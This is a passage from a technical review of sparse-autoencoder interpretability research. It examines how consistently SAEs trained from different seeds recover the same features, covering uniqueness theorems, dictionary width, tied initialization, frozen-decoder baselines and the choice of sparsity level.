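For 16 latents in 8 dimensions, the typical entry is then at least 0.26, and for 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions it is at least 0.036. Interference adds up over the active latents. If their strengths are comparable and they co-occur at random, the interference is about 0.37 of a typical strength with 3 active latents in the small case and 0.20 with 32 active latents in the large one. Training can reduce this interference by placing the overlap between latents that rarely fire together.

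### Where the theorem stops applying

Losing the round trip matters less than it seems because Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't require it. The theorem requires only that the generating dictionary satisfy the spark condition, and any other dictionary that reproduces the data then satisfies it too.

The condition of zero reconstruction error is harder to do without, and the same rank argument shows that it cannot be met. Suppose an SAE with as many latents as there are true features reconstructed the theorem's data exactly. Its dictionary would then be the true one, and each data point would have only one sparse code, which the encoder would have to return. For $k \ge 2$, the rank of $WA$ makes this impossible. A TopK SAE therefore cannot exactly reconstruct data varied enough to fix a wide dictionary.

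Garfinkle and Hillar prove a version that tolerates errors. If every reconstruction is within $\varepsilon$ of its target and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each learned direction is within $C\varepsilon$ of a true one, after reordering and rescaling. Two SAEs with small errors would then have to learn directions close to each other's. But $C$ can be very large when some data points with the same active features nearly line up, and no efficient way to compute it in general is known. Also, $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the error on the worst-reconstructed example, while SAE training lowers the average error.

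The amount of data is a smaller problem than it first appears, at least in synthetic experiments. In their main one, Song and colleagues used 16 true features, $k = 3$ and 50,000 samples. There are 560 ways to choose 3 features from 16, and the theorem they cite asks for

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2 = 3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$$

codes, almost nineteen times what they had. But that number buys a very strong guarantee, in which one fixed set of codes works for every dictionary that meets the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer also show that for a given dictionary, $k + 1$ random codes for each choice of active features suffice with probability one. Here that means $4 \times 560 = 2{,}240$ codes. With 50,000 samples spread evenly at random, each choice gets about 89, so the experiment had ample data.

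Training data for language models can't cover every combination of active latents. With 32,768 latents and $k = 32$, as in Paulo and Belrose's baseline, there are about $10^{109}$ possible combinations and only 8 billion training tokens. Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data need not contain every combination, as long as each direction occurs in enough different combinations that it is the only one they all share. Their deterministic guarantee still requires a huge number of samples per combination, although a fraction of that number was usually enough in their small simulations.

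Another assumption is that the activations come from a sparse dictionary. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that they can in an idealized classifier whose labels depend on sparse hidden variables through a linear compression that meets the spark condition. If training reaches the global optimum, the part of the activations that affects the output is a linear function of the hidden variables, and that function also meets the spark condition. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap between their theory and real data is the assumption that a true sparse process exists.

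In their experiments, a sparse inference method with supervision recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly at every sparsity level tested. When the method had to learn the dictionary without supervision, its correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 for one active variable and dropped notably as more became active. The method computes each code by optimization instead of using an SAE encoder, so the encoder cannot be the only obstacle to recovery. Uniqueness also does not guarantee that training will find the solution, and Hillar and Sommer leave the question of convergence open.

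The theorem still explains why an overcomplete dictionary need not be arbitrary. When the data are sparse and varied and the SAE has the right number of latents, there is one best dictionary instead of many equally good ones. Any remaining disagreement between seeds must then come from the encoder, the loss or the optimization, all of which the training recipe can affect.

### Too many latents and too few

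Song and colleagues tested this directly on synthetic data. They drew a random dictionary and activated $k$ random features in each sample, with strengths drawn from a normal distribution. They trained five seeds in the matched case, where the SAE has as many latents as features, and in cases with too many or too few latents. Each TopK SAE used the true value of $k$, since a wrong value lowers both scores.

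| SAE | Latents | True features | $k$ | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, matched | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | close to GT-MCC |
| Standard, matched | 16 | 16 | – | 0.63 | close to GT-MCC |
| TopK, too many latents | 160 | 80 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TopK, too few latents | 80 | 800 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The matched TopK result is the best evidence that the theory is somewhat relevant to SAEs. The 16 features share only 8 dimensions, so they interfere considerably in the encoder, yet all five runs came close to the true dictionary. An SAE can evidently find nearly the right directions even when its codes are inexact.

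The standard SAE peaked at 0.72 during training, then fell to 0.63. One-to-one matching lowers the chance score for dictionaries of this size from 0.68 to roughly 0.6, so the standard SAE ended barely above chance.

Song and colleagues suggest that TopK's advantage comes from exact sparsity, but negative strengths in their data may also contribute. About half of the strengths are negative, and a ReLU latent can only add its direction, not subtract it. A ReLU SAE would therefore need two latents per feature to represent both signs, but the standard SAE had one. The TopK encoder in their proof allows negative strengths. If the one in the experiment did too, part of the gap comes from the sign of the data. A fairer comparison would use non-negative strengths, which *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) considers more natural anyway, because the opposite of a feature's direction often stands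 for a different concept.

The theorem fails when there are too many latents, because the rival dictionary may then have more columns than the true one. Eighty latents can represent the true directions, but the data do not determine the other 80. Song and colleagues ranked the latents of a run by their similarity to the true features and found that similarity stayed high well past the 80th, so the spare latents were mostly near-copies of true features. One run may have three copies of a feature that another run has only once. One-to-one matching then pairs the extra copies with latents for other features, which lowers PW-MCC even though almost every latent closely matches a true feature. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity.

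They also counted how often the latents that best match the ground truth are among those that best match another run. This overlap grew during training, so the runs were converging on a shared set of latents, even though the spare latents kept the average down.

Garfinkle and Hillar's theory covers dictionaries with surplus columns, but for $k \ge 2$, each extra column reduces the number of true directions guaranteed to be recovered by at least one, and at twice the true width none are guaranteed. At that width, Song and colleagues' SAEs still found the true directions with a score of 0.95. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves uniqueness for the smallest set of features that can explain the data, whatever that set's size. SAE training does not minimize the number of features, because the researcher fixes the width in advance.

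Both scores drop when there are too few latents, which Song and colleagues attribute to the lack of capacity. These scores should also be compared with a baseline from random directions. Their appendix gives 20 dimensions for closely related runs with 800 features. Among 800 random directions in 20 dimensions, the nearest one to any given direction has an expected similarity of about 0.67. For 80 directions, the expected similarity is 0.56, and slightly lower under one-to-one matching. Compared with these values, a GT-MCC of 0.75 indicates only modest recovery, and a PW-MCC of 0.60 indicates only modest agreement.

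In an appendix experiment, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into equal clusters and drew all 8 active features of each sample from one cluster. As the number of clusters rose from 1 to 100, PW-MCC rose from 0.621 to 0.665 while GT-MCC stayed near 0.74. But with 100 clusters, each cluster has exactly 8 features, so every sample from it mixes all of them. Because the features' strengths are normally distributed, many other sets of 8 directions in the cluster's 8-dimensional subspace would reproduce the data equally well. No method could identify the individual features from such data, so in this setting a GT-MCC near 0.74 evidently doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

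### Frequent features are more consistent

An SAE for a language model probably has too few latents for everything the model represents, and some concepts are much more common than others. Song and colleagues modelled this with 800 features in 10 clusters of 80. The cluster frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the nth cluster is 1/n as common as the first. The SAE had only 80 latents.

The common clusters got more than their share of latents. The number assigned to a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.34. By that fit, the most common cluster, with 34% of the samples, gets about 36 of the 80 latents, and the rarest, with 3.4%, gets fewer than two. Training favors common features because a latent for one reduces the reconstruction error on more examples.

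Song and colleagues infer that one SAE can have too many latents for some concepts and too few for others. Common concepts get enough latents to be learned consistently, with some risk of duplicates, while too few are left for the rare concepts, so which of those get latents can vary by seed. The 10-cluster experiments cover only the case of too few latents, since even the most common cluster has fewer latents than features. In a larger simulation with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, matched latents that fired more often were more similar across runs. This relationship was weak or absent in the small model when they made the frequencies very unequal.

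They found the same pattern in a language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of residual-stream activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, matched the latents of two runs and grouped the pairs by how often they fire:

| Activations per million tokens | Share of latents | Mean cosine similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.8% | 0.514 | 0.28 |
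| 2.4–54.1 | 15.6% | 0.742 | 0.30 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 61.6% | 0.837 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 21.8% | 0.888 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.2% | 0.964 | 0.09 |

Similarity rises with each row, and the lowest mean is still far above the chance level of about 0.15. The two extreme rows, with means of 0.514 and 0.964, together contain only 1% of the latents. For the other 99%, the means run from 0.742 to 0.888. The large standard deviations in the first two rows show that many rare latents have close counterparts in the other run, while others have almost none.

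Competition for capacity is one explanation, but rare latents also get less training. Over 500 million tokens, a latent in the first row fires between 50 and 1,200 times, while one that fires a thousand times per million tokens fires half a million times. The table cannot separate the two causes, but longer runs at the same width could, because rare latents should catch up if the cause is too little training but not if it is a shortage of latents.

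Firing frequency also explains part of the difference between types of SAE. Song and colleagues broke PW-MCC down by firing rate for four types and found that standard SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent) have many rarely active latents that match poorly, while TopK SAEs have few. A training recipe can therefore raise average PW-MCC by leaving fewer latents nearly unused, even if it doesn't make the frequently active ones more consistent.

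## Initializing the decoder and tying the encoder to it

The random seed sets the initial direction of every decoder vector. A training recipe can change how these directions are drawn, how long the vectors are, and whether the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose (tied initialization). These choices add almost no compute, and tied initialization is now a common default. The most direct evidence that it makes runs more similar comes from a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. A recipe with tied initialization doubled the average similarity between runs, but fewer than 2% of latents met the strict test for being shared.

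### Where the decoder vectors start

Gao and colleagues' recipe starts each decoder vector as a random direction of length one and points the matching encoder vector the same way. SAEBench, a benchmark suite that also supplies SAE training code, has similar defaults, according to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, by Jedryszek and Crook. Random directions from two seeds barely overlap when there are hundreds of dimensions, so agreement well above chance has to come from training.

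The starting length of the decoder vectors matters most for a standard SAE, because about half of its latents fire on any input before training. If the encoder and decoder start tied, with unit-length vectors and zero biases, the latents' contributions sum to roughly $n/(2d)$ times the centred input. With 32,768 latents ($n$) in 768 dimensions ($d$), the first reconstruction is about 21 times too large. Starting with vectors of length 0.1 makes it a hundred times smaller, because the encoder and decoder each shrink tenfold. A TopK SAE avoids the problem because only $k$ latents fire.

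Many recipes also keep the decoder vectors at length one throughout training. Stevens's page of practical advice, *Training SAEs*, also recommends removing the part of each gradient that would only change the vector's length. Rescaling the vector would undo that change, but that part of the gradient would still distort the running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps. The standard SAE that Song and colleagues trained leaves the lengths free. It multiplies each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its decoder vector, so training can't lower the penalty by lengthening the vectors and shrinking the activations.

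Random directions ignore the fact that activations fill some directions much more than others. Data-point initialization instead starts each latent near a randomly chosen training activation. In the version that Stevens describes, with $\mu$ as the mean activation and $r$ as a random vector, the starting encoder vector is

$$w = p\,(x - \mu) + (1 - p)\,r$$

and the decoder is the encoder's transpose. Stevens reports that Anthropic suggests $p = 0.8$ for SAEs and 0.4 for one type of crosscoder, a related dictionary that covers several layers or models. If $x - \mu$ and $r$ are perpendicular and equally long, the starting vector has a cosine of 0.97 with the data point at $p = 0.8$ and 0.55 at $p = 0.4$.

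Stevens recommends this method because it works well in practice and may improve sparsity and reconstruction early in training. These reasons don't concern consistency across seeds. Two seeds choose different data points, but common concepts will appear among the starting points of both. A concept present in one activation in 10,000 has a 4% chance of being absent from a set of 32,768 starting points. For a concept present in one in 100,000, the chance is 72%. Data-point initialization could therefore improve consistency most for common concepts, which are already more consistent than rare ones.

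### How a tied start matches the two vectors

Jedryszek and Crook describe a latent with a tied start as an approximately self-consistent "detector" and "writer": the direction it looks for is also the direction it adds. The gradients show why this helps. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ now be the part of an activation that the SAE has not reconstructed. Leaving out any sparsity penalty, gradient descent moves the two vectors of an active latent $i$ as follows:

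$$\Delta v_i \propto z_i\, r, \qquad \Delta e_i \propto (v_i \cdot r)\,(x - b)$$

The decoder vector $v_i$ moves toward the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses, and moves further when the latent fires strongly. The encoder vector moves toward the input if adding more of $v_i$ would reduce the error, and away from it otherwise. Neither vector changes on inputs where the latent is inactive.

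Consider a latent that fires alone, with a decoder vector of length one and no bias. Its contribution changes the squared error by

$$z_i^2 - 2 z_i\, v_i \cdot (x - b)$$

When the encoder and decoder vectors start tied, $z_i$ equals $v_i \cdot (x - b)$, so the error falls by $z_i^2$. If they are instead independent random draws, $v_i \cdot (x - b)$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The second term then cancels on average, and the error rises by an average of $z_i^2$, although it can fall on a particular input. The error rises because an untied latent initially detects one pattern and adds an unrelated one, until training brings the two vectors together.

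Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, shows how that happens. Early in training, if the reconstruction is still small, $r$ is close to $x - b$. Let $M_i$ be the average of $(x-b)(x-b)^\top$ over the training inputs, with zero in place of the product wherever latent $i$ is inactive. With no bias, and up to a common factor,

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = M_i e_i, \qquad \frac{de_i}{dt} = M_i v_i$$

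Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\frac{d(e_i + v_i)}{dt} = M_i (e_i + v_i), \qquad \frac{d(e_i - v_i)}{dt} = -M_i (e_i - v_i)$$

Since $M_i$ has no negative eigenvalues, the sum of the two vectors grows and their difference shrinks. With a tied start, the difference begins at zero and stays there as long as the approximation holds. With an untied start, the difference decays slowly for a latent that rarely fires, because its $M_i$ is small. This is one reason to expect tied starts to leave fewer dead latents.

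Tying does not determine which pattern a latent learns, though. The matrix $M_i$ depends on which inputs activate the latent, and that depends on the latent's random starting direction. A tied start can therefore help runs that would otherwise stall in poor solutions, but if many dictionaries are equally good, it does not lead different seeds to the same one.

### Tied at the start or tied throughout

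Some early SAEs kept the encoder equal to the decoder's transpose throughout training. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early blog post, argues against this. The decoder vector should match the direction that a feature adds to the activation, while the encoder vector should detect that feature without responding to others. The same vector is best for both only if the features are perpendicular.

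If two features have unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ with a cosine of 0.3, an encoder vector equal to $v_1$ picks up 0.3 of the second feature's strength. The vector $(v_1 - 0.3\,v_2)/0.91$ responds fully to the first feature and not at all to the second. Its cosine with $v_1$ is 0.95, so removing the interference takes only a small rotation. Permanent tying prevents this rotation, but tying only at initialization allows it once other latents contribute to the reconstruction and the early approximation no longer holds.

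The post's SAEs had separate encoder and decoder weights, which ended up much further from tied. The median cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5, excluding latents that fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. A bug also made the decoder vectors drift from length one, and the post says this bug may have affected other results.

The rare latents made up about 60% of the dictionary. Their encoder vectors nearly all pointed in one direction, and a second seed produced almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two runs' average encoder vectors. Their decoder vectors were scattered. These latents detected nearly the same thing in both runs, even though they had little effect on reconstruction and no clear interpretation. Similar encoder vectors are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that two runs have learned the same features.

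### The MNIST experiment

Jedryszek and Crook compared recipes on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their SAEs took the 784 pixel values directly, with no other network involved, and had 1,568 latents and an L1 penalty on latent activity. Three seeds per recipe gave these results:

| Start | Weight penalty | MMCS | Nearest neighbour above 0.7 | Shared, all latents | Shared, alive latents |
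|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | None | 0.24 | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tied, constrained decoder | None | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Untied | L1 | 0.33 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Tied, constrained decoder | L1 | 0.55 | 51.6% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Untied | L2 | 0.51 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Tied, constrained decoder | L2 | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

The L1 and L2 penalties in the table apply to the encoder and decoder weights and are added to the penalty on latent activity. A latent counts as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

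The first two rows test the starting recipe. Random dictionaries of this size would have an MMCS of about 0.13, so the untied runs agreed somewhat more than chance and the tied runs much more. The latents behind the 0.48 average vary widely, since 48.3% of them have a neighbour with cosine similarity above 0.7 and the others can therefore average at most 0.27.

Yet only 1.7% of latents count as shared under the stricter one-to-one test, which also covers the encoder. This is possibly because many latents have the same nearest neighbour. If the decoder vectors all resembled an average digit, nearest-neighbour scores would rise without each latent having a distinct match.

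Encoders may also differ between seeds because some of their weights are never trained. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are blank in every image. If blank pixels have the value zero, the encoder weights for them always have zero gradient, because the gradient is proportional to the pixel's value. Those weights keep their random starting values. Training does correct the decoder weights for the same pixels, because any ink they add to a blank pixel counts as an error. A latent from one run could therefore add the same pen stroke as a latent from another run, even though their encoder vectors differ.

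A weight penalty would shrink the leftover encoder weights. This is consistent with the tied rows, where adding an L1 penalty raises the shared fraction from 1.7% to 14.1% but raises the nearest-neighbour fraction only from 48.3% to 51.6%. Jedryszek and Crook did not test this explanation. A one-to-one score for the decoder alone would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder.

The choice of measure also affects which recipe looks best. With a tied start, the L2 penalty lowers MMCS from 0.48 to 0.39 but raises the shared fraction from 1.7% to 12.5%, or 22.5% among alive latents. In the untied L1 runs, counting only alive latents instead lowers the shared fraction from 3.2% to 0.6%. Most of the shared latents in those runs evidently had encoder and decoder vectors that were nearly unrelated or had collapsed.

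### Tying and the norm constraint changed together

The experiment can't show that tying caused the improvement, because the tied runs also kept every decoder vector at length one. The paper is inconsistent about whether the untied runs did. According to the table's caption, all the results use unit-norm decoder columns, but in the text the untied runs are unconstrained. The row labels support the text, since only the tied rows are labeled as having a constrained decoder. The shared fraction without a weight penalty is also inconsistent, at 1.9% in the text and 1.74% in the table.

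If the text is right, the constraint could explain part of the gain. Without it, an SAE can reduce its L1 activity penalty by lengthening its decoder vectors instead of using fewer latents. The untied runs may then have used more latents per image, and codes that are less sparse determine the dictionary less well. The paper doesn't give the number of active latents for each recipe, so this remains possible. If the caption is right, both groups had the constraint and tying is the more likely cause.

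Training SAEs with all four combinations of tied or untied initialization and constrained or unconstrained decoder norms would separate the effects of tying and the constraint. Jedryszek and Crook used both tying and the constraint in all their language-model runs, and fewer than 2% of latents were shared across seeds when they trained without a weight penalty. Tied initialization and unit-length decoder vectors are therefore not enough for high consistency by the strict measure.

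The larger studies of consistency do not isolate the effect of the initialization method either. Song and colleagues varied the type of SAE, the sparsity level and the penalty strength, but not the distribution of starting directions or the tying of the encoder to the decoder. Their comparison of SAE types cannot isolate this effect, because the types differ in several ways at once. Paulo and Belrose varied the dictionary's width, the number of active latents, the training time and the type of SAE. They drew new starting weights for each run, which measures sensitivity to those weights under one initialization method but does not show whether another method would reduce it.

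### Agreement from a shared start

Runs with the same starting weights can agree simply because training has not moved the decoder vectors very far. Only agreement between runs with different starting weights is evidence that training on the data leads to a particular dictionary.

DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs used one seed, so SAEs of the same size on neighbouring layers probably began with the same decoder. Latent 500 on one layer and latent 500 on the next would then have begun as the same vector, and some of the similarity that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers could be left over from that start. To measure the effect of the shared seed, someone would have to retrain SAEs on neighbouring layers with different seeds and repeat the matching.

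How much a shared start contributes depends on how far the decoder vectors move. Suppose two runs start a latent with the same unit vector $u$, and each run's final vector has cosine $c$ with $u$. If the two changes are unrelated, the final vectors have an expected cosine of

$$c \times c = c^2$$

If two vectors start out identical and each still has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that starting vector after training, their expected cosine similarity with each other is 0.81, even if the two runs learned nothing in common.

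### What frozen decoders can do

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an SAE works when its decoder stays at or near its random initialization. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder vectors stay fixed and only the rest of the SAE is trained. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder vectors can move, but after every step the training code pulls back any vector whose cosine similarity with its starting vector has fallen below 0.8. A separate baseline freezes the encoder.

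Their main experiments used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The table covers BatchTopK, one of the three types of SAE they tested there. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each input. The table compares explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs, with the similarity that $c^2$ predicts for two runs that start from the same point and move as far as the limit allows in unrelated directions.

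| Lowest allowed cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Predicted similarity with a shared start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0.85 | Not fixed by the start |

Two runs with the same frozen decoder would have a perfect PW-MCC, even though their decoders learned nothing and give the worst reconstructions of the activations. If the frozen decoders were initialized from different seeds, PW-MCC would be at chance level. When runs start from the same decoder, PW-MCC is therefore uninformative unless it is reported with how far the decoder vectors moved during training.

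Different starts also limit how closely soft-frozen runs can agree. In this experiment, the random starting vector nearest to a given feature direction, out of 73,728, has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving that vector as far toward the feature as the 0.8 limit allows raises the cosine to about 0.67. If two runs with different seeds both do this for the same feature, their latents have a cosine of only about 0.45. Two runs with a shared start can reach 0.64 even when their changes are unrelated, so sharing a start can raise the cosine between runs more than learning the same feature does.

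Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting weights. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder vectors had barely changed direction. For the 10% point, they report cosines with the starting vectors near 0.8 in the text but concentrated near 1 in the figure's caption. They call this lazy training, meaning that small changes to the random starting weights account for most of the gain in reconstruction.

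The decoder vectors probably move much further by the end of training. If they stayed within the 0.8 limit on their own, enforcing it would barely change explained variance, but explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.79. Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached a PW-MCC of 0.82 across different seeds. By the same calculation as above, latents held to the 0.8 limit would reach only about 0.5 in a space with that many dimensions. Many of the vectors in those SAEs must have moved well away from where they began, although the model and the type of SAE are different.

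The frozen baselines also help explain why latents found by only one seed can look meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE and predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. The average accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one. A latent can have a clear description even if its decoder vector stays close to a random direction. Nothing would lead a run with another seed to that direction.

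The same experiments compared uniformly random starting vectors with vectors that had the same covariance as the activations, and so favoured the directions in which the activations vary most. The covariance-matched vectors raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 in a frozen decoder but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11 in a frozen encoder. Vectors concentrated in the same few directions may reconstruct the activations well but detect too many of the same inputs.

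At layer 19, the frozen decoder gained about as much from the data-based vectors, but the frozen encoder lost only 0.04. An SAE whose encoder and decoder start from the same data-based vectors might therefore begin with good decoder vectors and poor encoder vectors, which training can then correct. These scores measure how well a single SAE works, so they don't show whether data-based initialization makes SAEs trained from different seeds more consistent.

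### Methods that enforce agreement

Some methods constrain training so that runs agree, rather than relying on a better initialization. With Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE, runs that use the same reference points all search the same limited set of dictionaries. Song and colleagues warn that such geometric constraints may improve stability but make the SAE somewhat less able to represent the data. Part of the agreement measured between archetypal SAEs may also come from the shared initial decoder that *Ablating Archetypes* identified.

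Mutual Feature Regularization, from Marks and colleagues, trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. The motivation, according to Jedryszek and Crook, is that features that recur across runs are more likely to be real. But once training pushes the SAEs toward similar features, a high similarity score between them is no longer independent evidence that the features are real. The method could still help, and Paulo and Belrose report that Marks and colleagues improved TopK SAEs by aligning two seeds this way. A fair test of consistency would be to train two groups of SAEs, with different seeds and no link between the groups, and compare a dictionary from one group with a dictionary from the other.

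## The sparsity level and the rule that enforces it

Training an SAE requires choosing how many latents may fire on an input (the sparsity level) and which rule enforces that number. Both choices affect how much runs agree. These effects are hard to use because a low sparsity level can lead every run to the same wrong dictionary, and the two largest studies of consistency disagree about which rule is better.

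### Too many active latents, or too few

When $k$ is larger than the number of features present in an input, several dictionaries can fit the data equally well. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, and each input contains exactly one of them. With $k = 1$, an SAE with three latents must learn all three directions to reconstruct every input. With $k = 2$, latents at 0 and 60 degrees can together reconstruct the feature at 30 degrees, so the third latent can point anywhere and its direction may differ between runs. Song and colleagues describe a similar problem in larger SAEs, where near-duplicate latents compete to represent one feature and the starting weights influence which one a run learns.

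When $k$ is too small, the SAE has to merge features or leave some out. Merging can lower the error even if the dictionary has a latent for every feature. Take two features with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, both with strength 1, and a TopK SAE with $k = 1$, no offset and an encoder equal to the decoder's transpose. Feature 1 occurs alone with probability $p$, and both features occur together with probability $q$. The correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both occur, which gives an expected squared error of $q$. If the latent for feature 1 tilts by an angle $\theta$ toward $f_2$, it wins the competition on inputs that contain both features, and the expected error becomes

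$$p \sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

Tilting the latent by a small angle $\theta$ adds about $p\theta^2$ to the error and removes about $2q\theta$, so some tilt always lowers the error. The angle that minimizes the error satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. For $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ it is 17 degrees, which lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.070. The latent then has a cosine of 0.96 with its own feature and 0.29 with the other one.

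This formula doesn't depend on the seed. A second run could tilt the same latent by the same angle, or it could tilt the latent for feature 2 toward feature 1. If the two features are equally common, PW-MCC is 1 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. The runs can therefore agree almost perfectly even though each has a latent that blends two features.

### Dictionaries that are sparse but wrong

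Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this kind of blending in trained SAEs. Their smallest experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started from the correct dictionary, training moved the SAE away from it, and the latents for the four features each gained a positive component of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, the component was negative too.

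The four unrelated features did not mix with one another, although they sometimes occurred together. The SAE's offset can absorb the average contribution of a missing feature, which is probably why only correlated features mixed. The two-feature example above has no offset, so any co-occurrence is enough to cause mixing.

A larger experiment has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many correct latents, along with some that blended features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most common features were damaged most. Training produces these blends because they lower the squared error. With five active latents, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the exact true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary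 is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it regardless of initialization.

This matters for consistency because the correlations in the data that encourage blending are the same for every seed. If $k$ is too large, the correct dictionary can still be among the best solutions, but so are others, and runs may settle on different ones. If $k$ is too small, the correct dictionary is no longer a solution, and there may be a blended one that all seeds can find. A consistency score would therefore detect a $k$ that is too large but could miss one that is too small.

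The sparsity level at which training starts also matters, even when it ends at the correct one. In the 50-feature setting, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs from different starting L0s, moving each to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and holding it there for another 5,000. An SAE that began at 20 recovered the correct features. One that began at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end, so raising $k$ late in training doesn't reliably correct them. In Song and colleagues' language-model runs, the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs had a sparsity warmup over the first 5,000 steps, but the TopK SAEs did not. If the warmup raised the penalty gradually from a low value, as is usual, the L1 and JumpReLU runs approached their final sparsity from a higher L0, which is the safer direction.

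### Recovery when $k$ is wrong

Song and colleagues varied $k$ in a synthetic experiment. They drew 40 random feature directions in 8 dimensions and activated exactly 8 features in each of 50,000 samples, with normally distributed strengths. They trained TopK SAEs with 40 latents, five for each even $k$ from 2 to 16. GT-MCC, averaged over the last 100 training steps, peaked at $k = 8$. It fell sharply as $k$ dropped below 8 and more gradually as $k$ rose above it.

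The asymmetry agrees with what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found, but the peak's location is weak evidence that the best $k$ equals the true sparsity. The experiment has 8 active features and 8 dimensions, so a peak at 8 could reflect either number. Repeating it with 8 active features in 20 dimensions would distinguish the two explanations.

The uniqueness theorem for sparse data doesn't apply here either, because it requires a spark above $2k = 16$ and the spark cannot exceed 9 in 8 dimensions. Almost any 8 latents span the whole space, so if the encoder supplies the right strengths, they can reproduce any input exactly and the true dictionary would reconstruct no better than a random one. The features may still leave traces in the statistics of the data, which overcomplete versions of independent component analysis use to find directions, and the limits of the encoder may favour some dictionaries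 over others, but the theorem covers neither effect. The null similarity is also high, since the nearest of 40 random directions in 8 dimensions has an expected similarity of about 0.76, or somewhat less under one-to-one matching.

Based on this curve, Song and colleagues advise anyone unsure of the true sparsity to err toward a $k$ that is 1.2 to 1.5 times too large, and to train with several values of $k$ while watching PW-MCC. In the main text they cite this experiment as showing that both GT-MCC and PW-MCC fall when $k$ is too small or too large, but the experiment reports only GT-MCC. They also, however, list poor reconstruction combined with high PW-MCC as a warning sign that $k$ is too small and the runs have found features that are "consistent but incomplete". They could have computed PW-MCC from the five runs at each $k$ to show whether it really falls when $k$ is too small.

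### The effect of $k$ on language models

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that raising $k$ lowers the share of latents that two TopK SAEs have in common. The mean similarity of matched latents also falls, so the 0.7 threshold doesn't explain the drop. Agreement fell even though a larger $k$ gives the average latent more training, which should make runs agree more. The average latent fires on $k/n$ of the tokens.

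Paulo and Belrose use the result to argue that feature absorption is probably not the main cause of disagreement between seeds. In feature absorption, a specific latent, such as one for the word "lion", fires, but a general latent that should also fire, such as one for words starting with L, does not. Absorption gets worse with fewer active latents and with longer training, yet both changes make runs agree more. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their SAEs on MLP outputs, though the existing test for it was designed mostly for the residual stream.

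Song and colleagues tried $k$ values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 on each of two models. On Pythia-160M, the TopK SAE had its highest PW-MCC at $k = 20$, the smallest value tried, so the best value may be lower still. The standard SAE likewise did best with the strongest of the six L1 coefficients tried, 0.06. Both results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that sparser codes make runs on Pythia more consistent.

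On Gemma-2-2B, consistency was highest at $k = 80$ and lower at 40 and 20. For the standard SAE, the best L1 coefficient was 0.03, in the middle of the range. Song and colleagues used only two seeds on Gemma, so each setting has a single pair of runs, and small differences between neighbouring values of $k$ could be noise.

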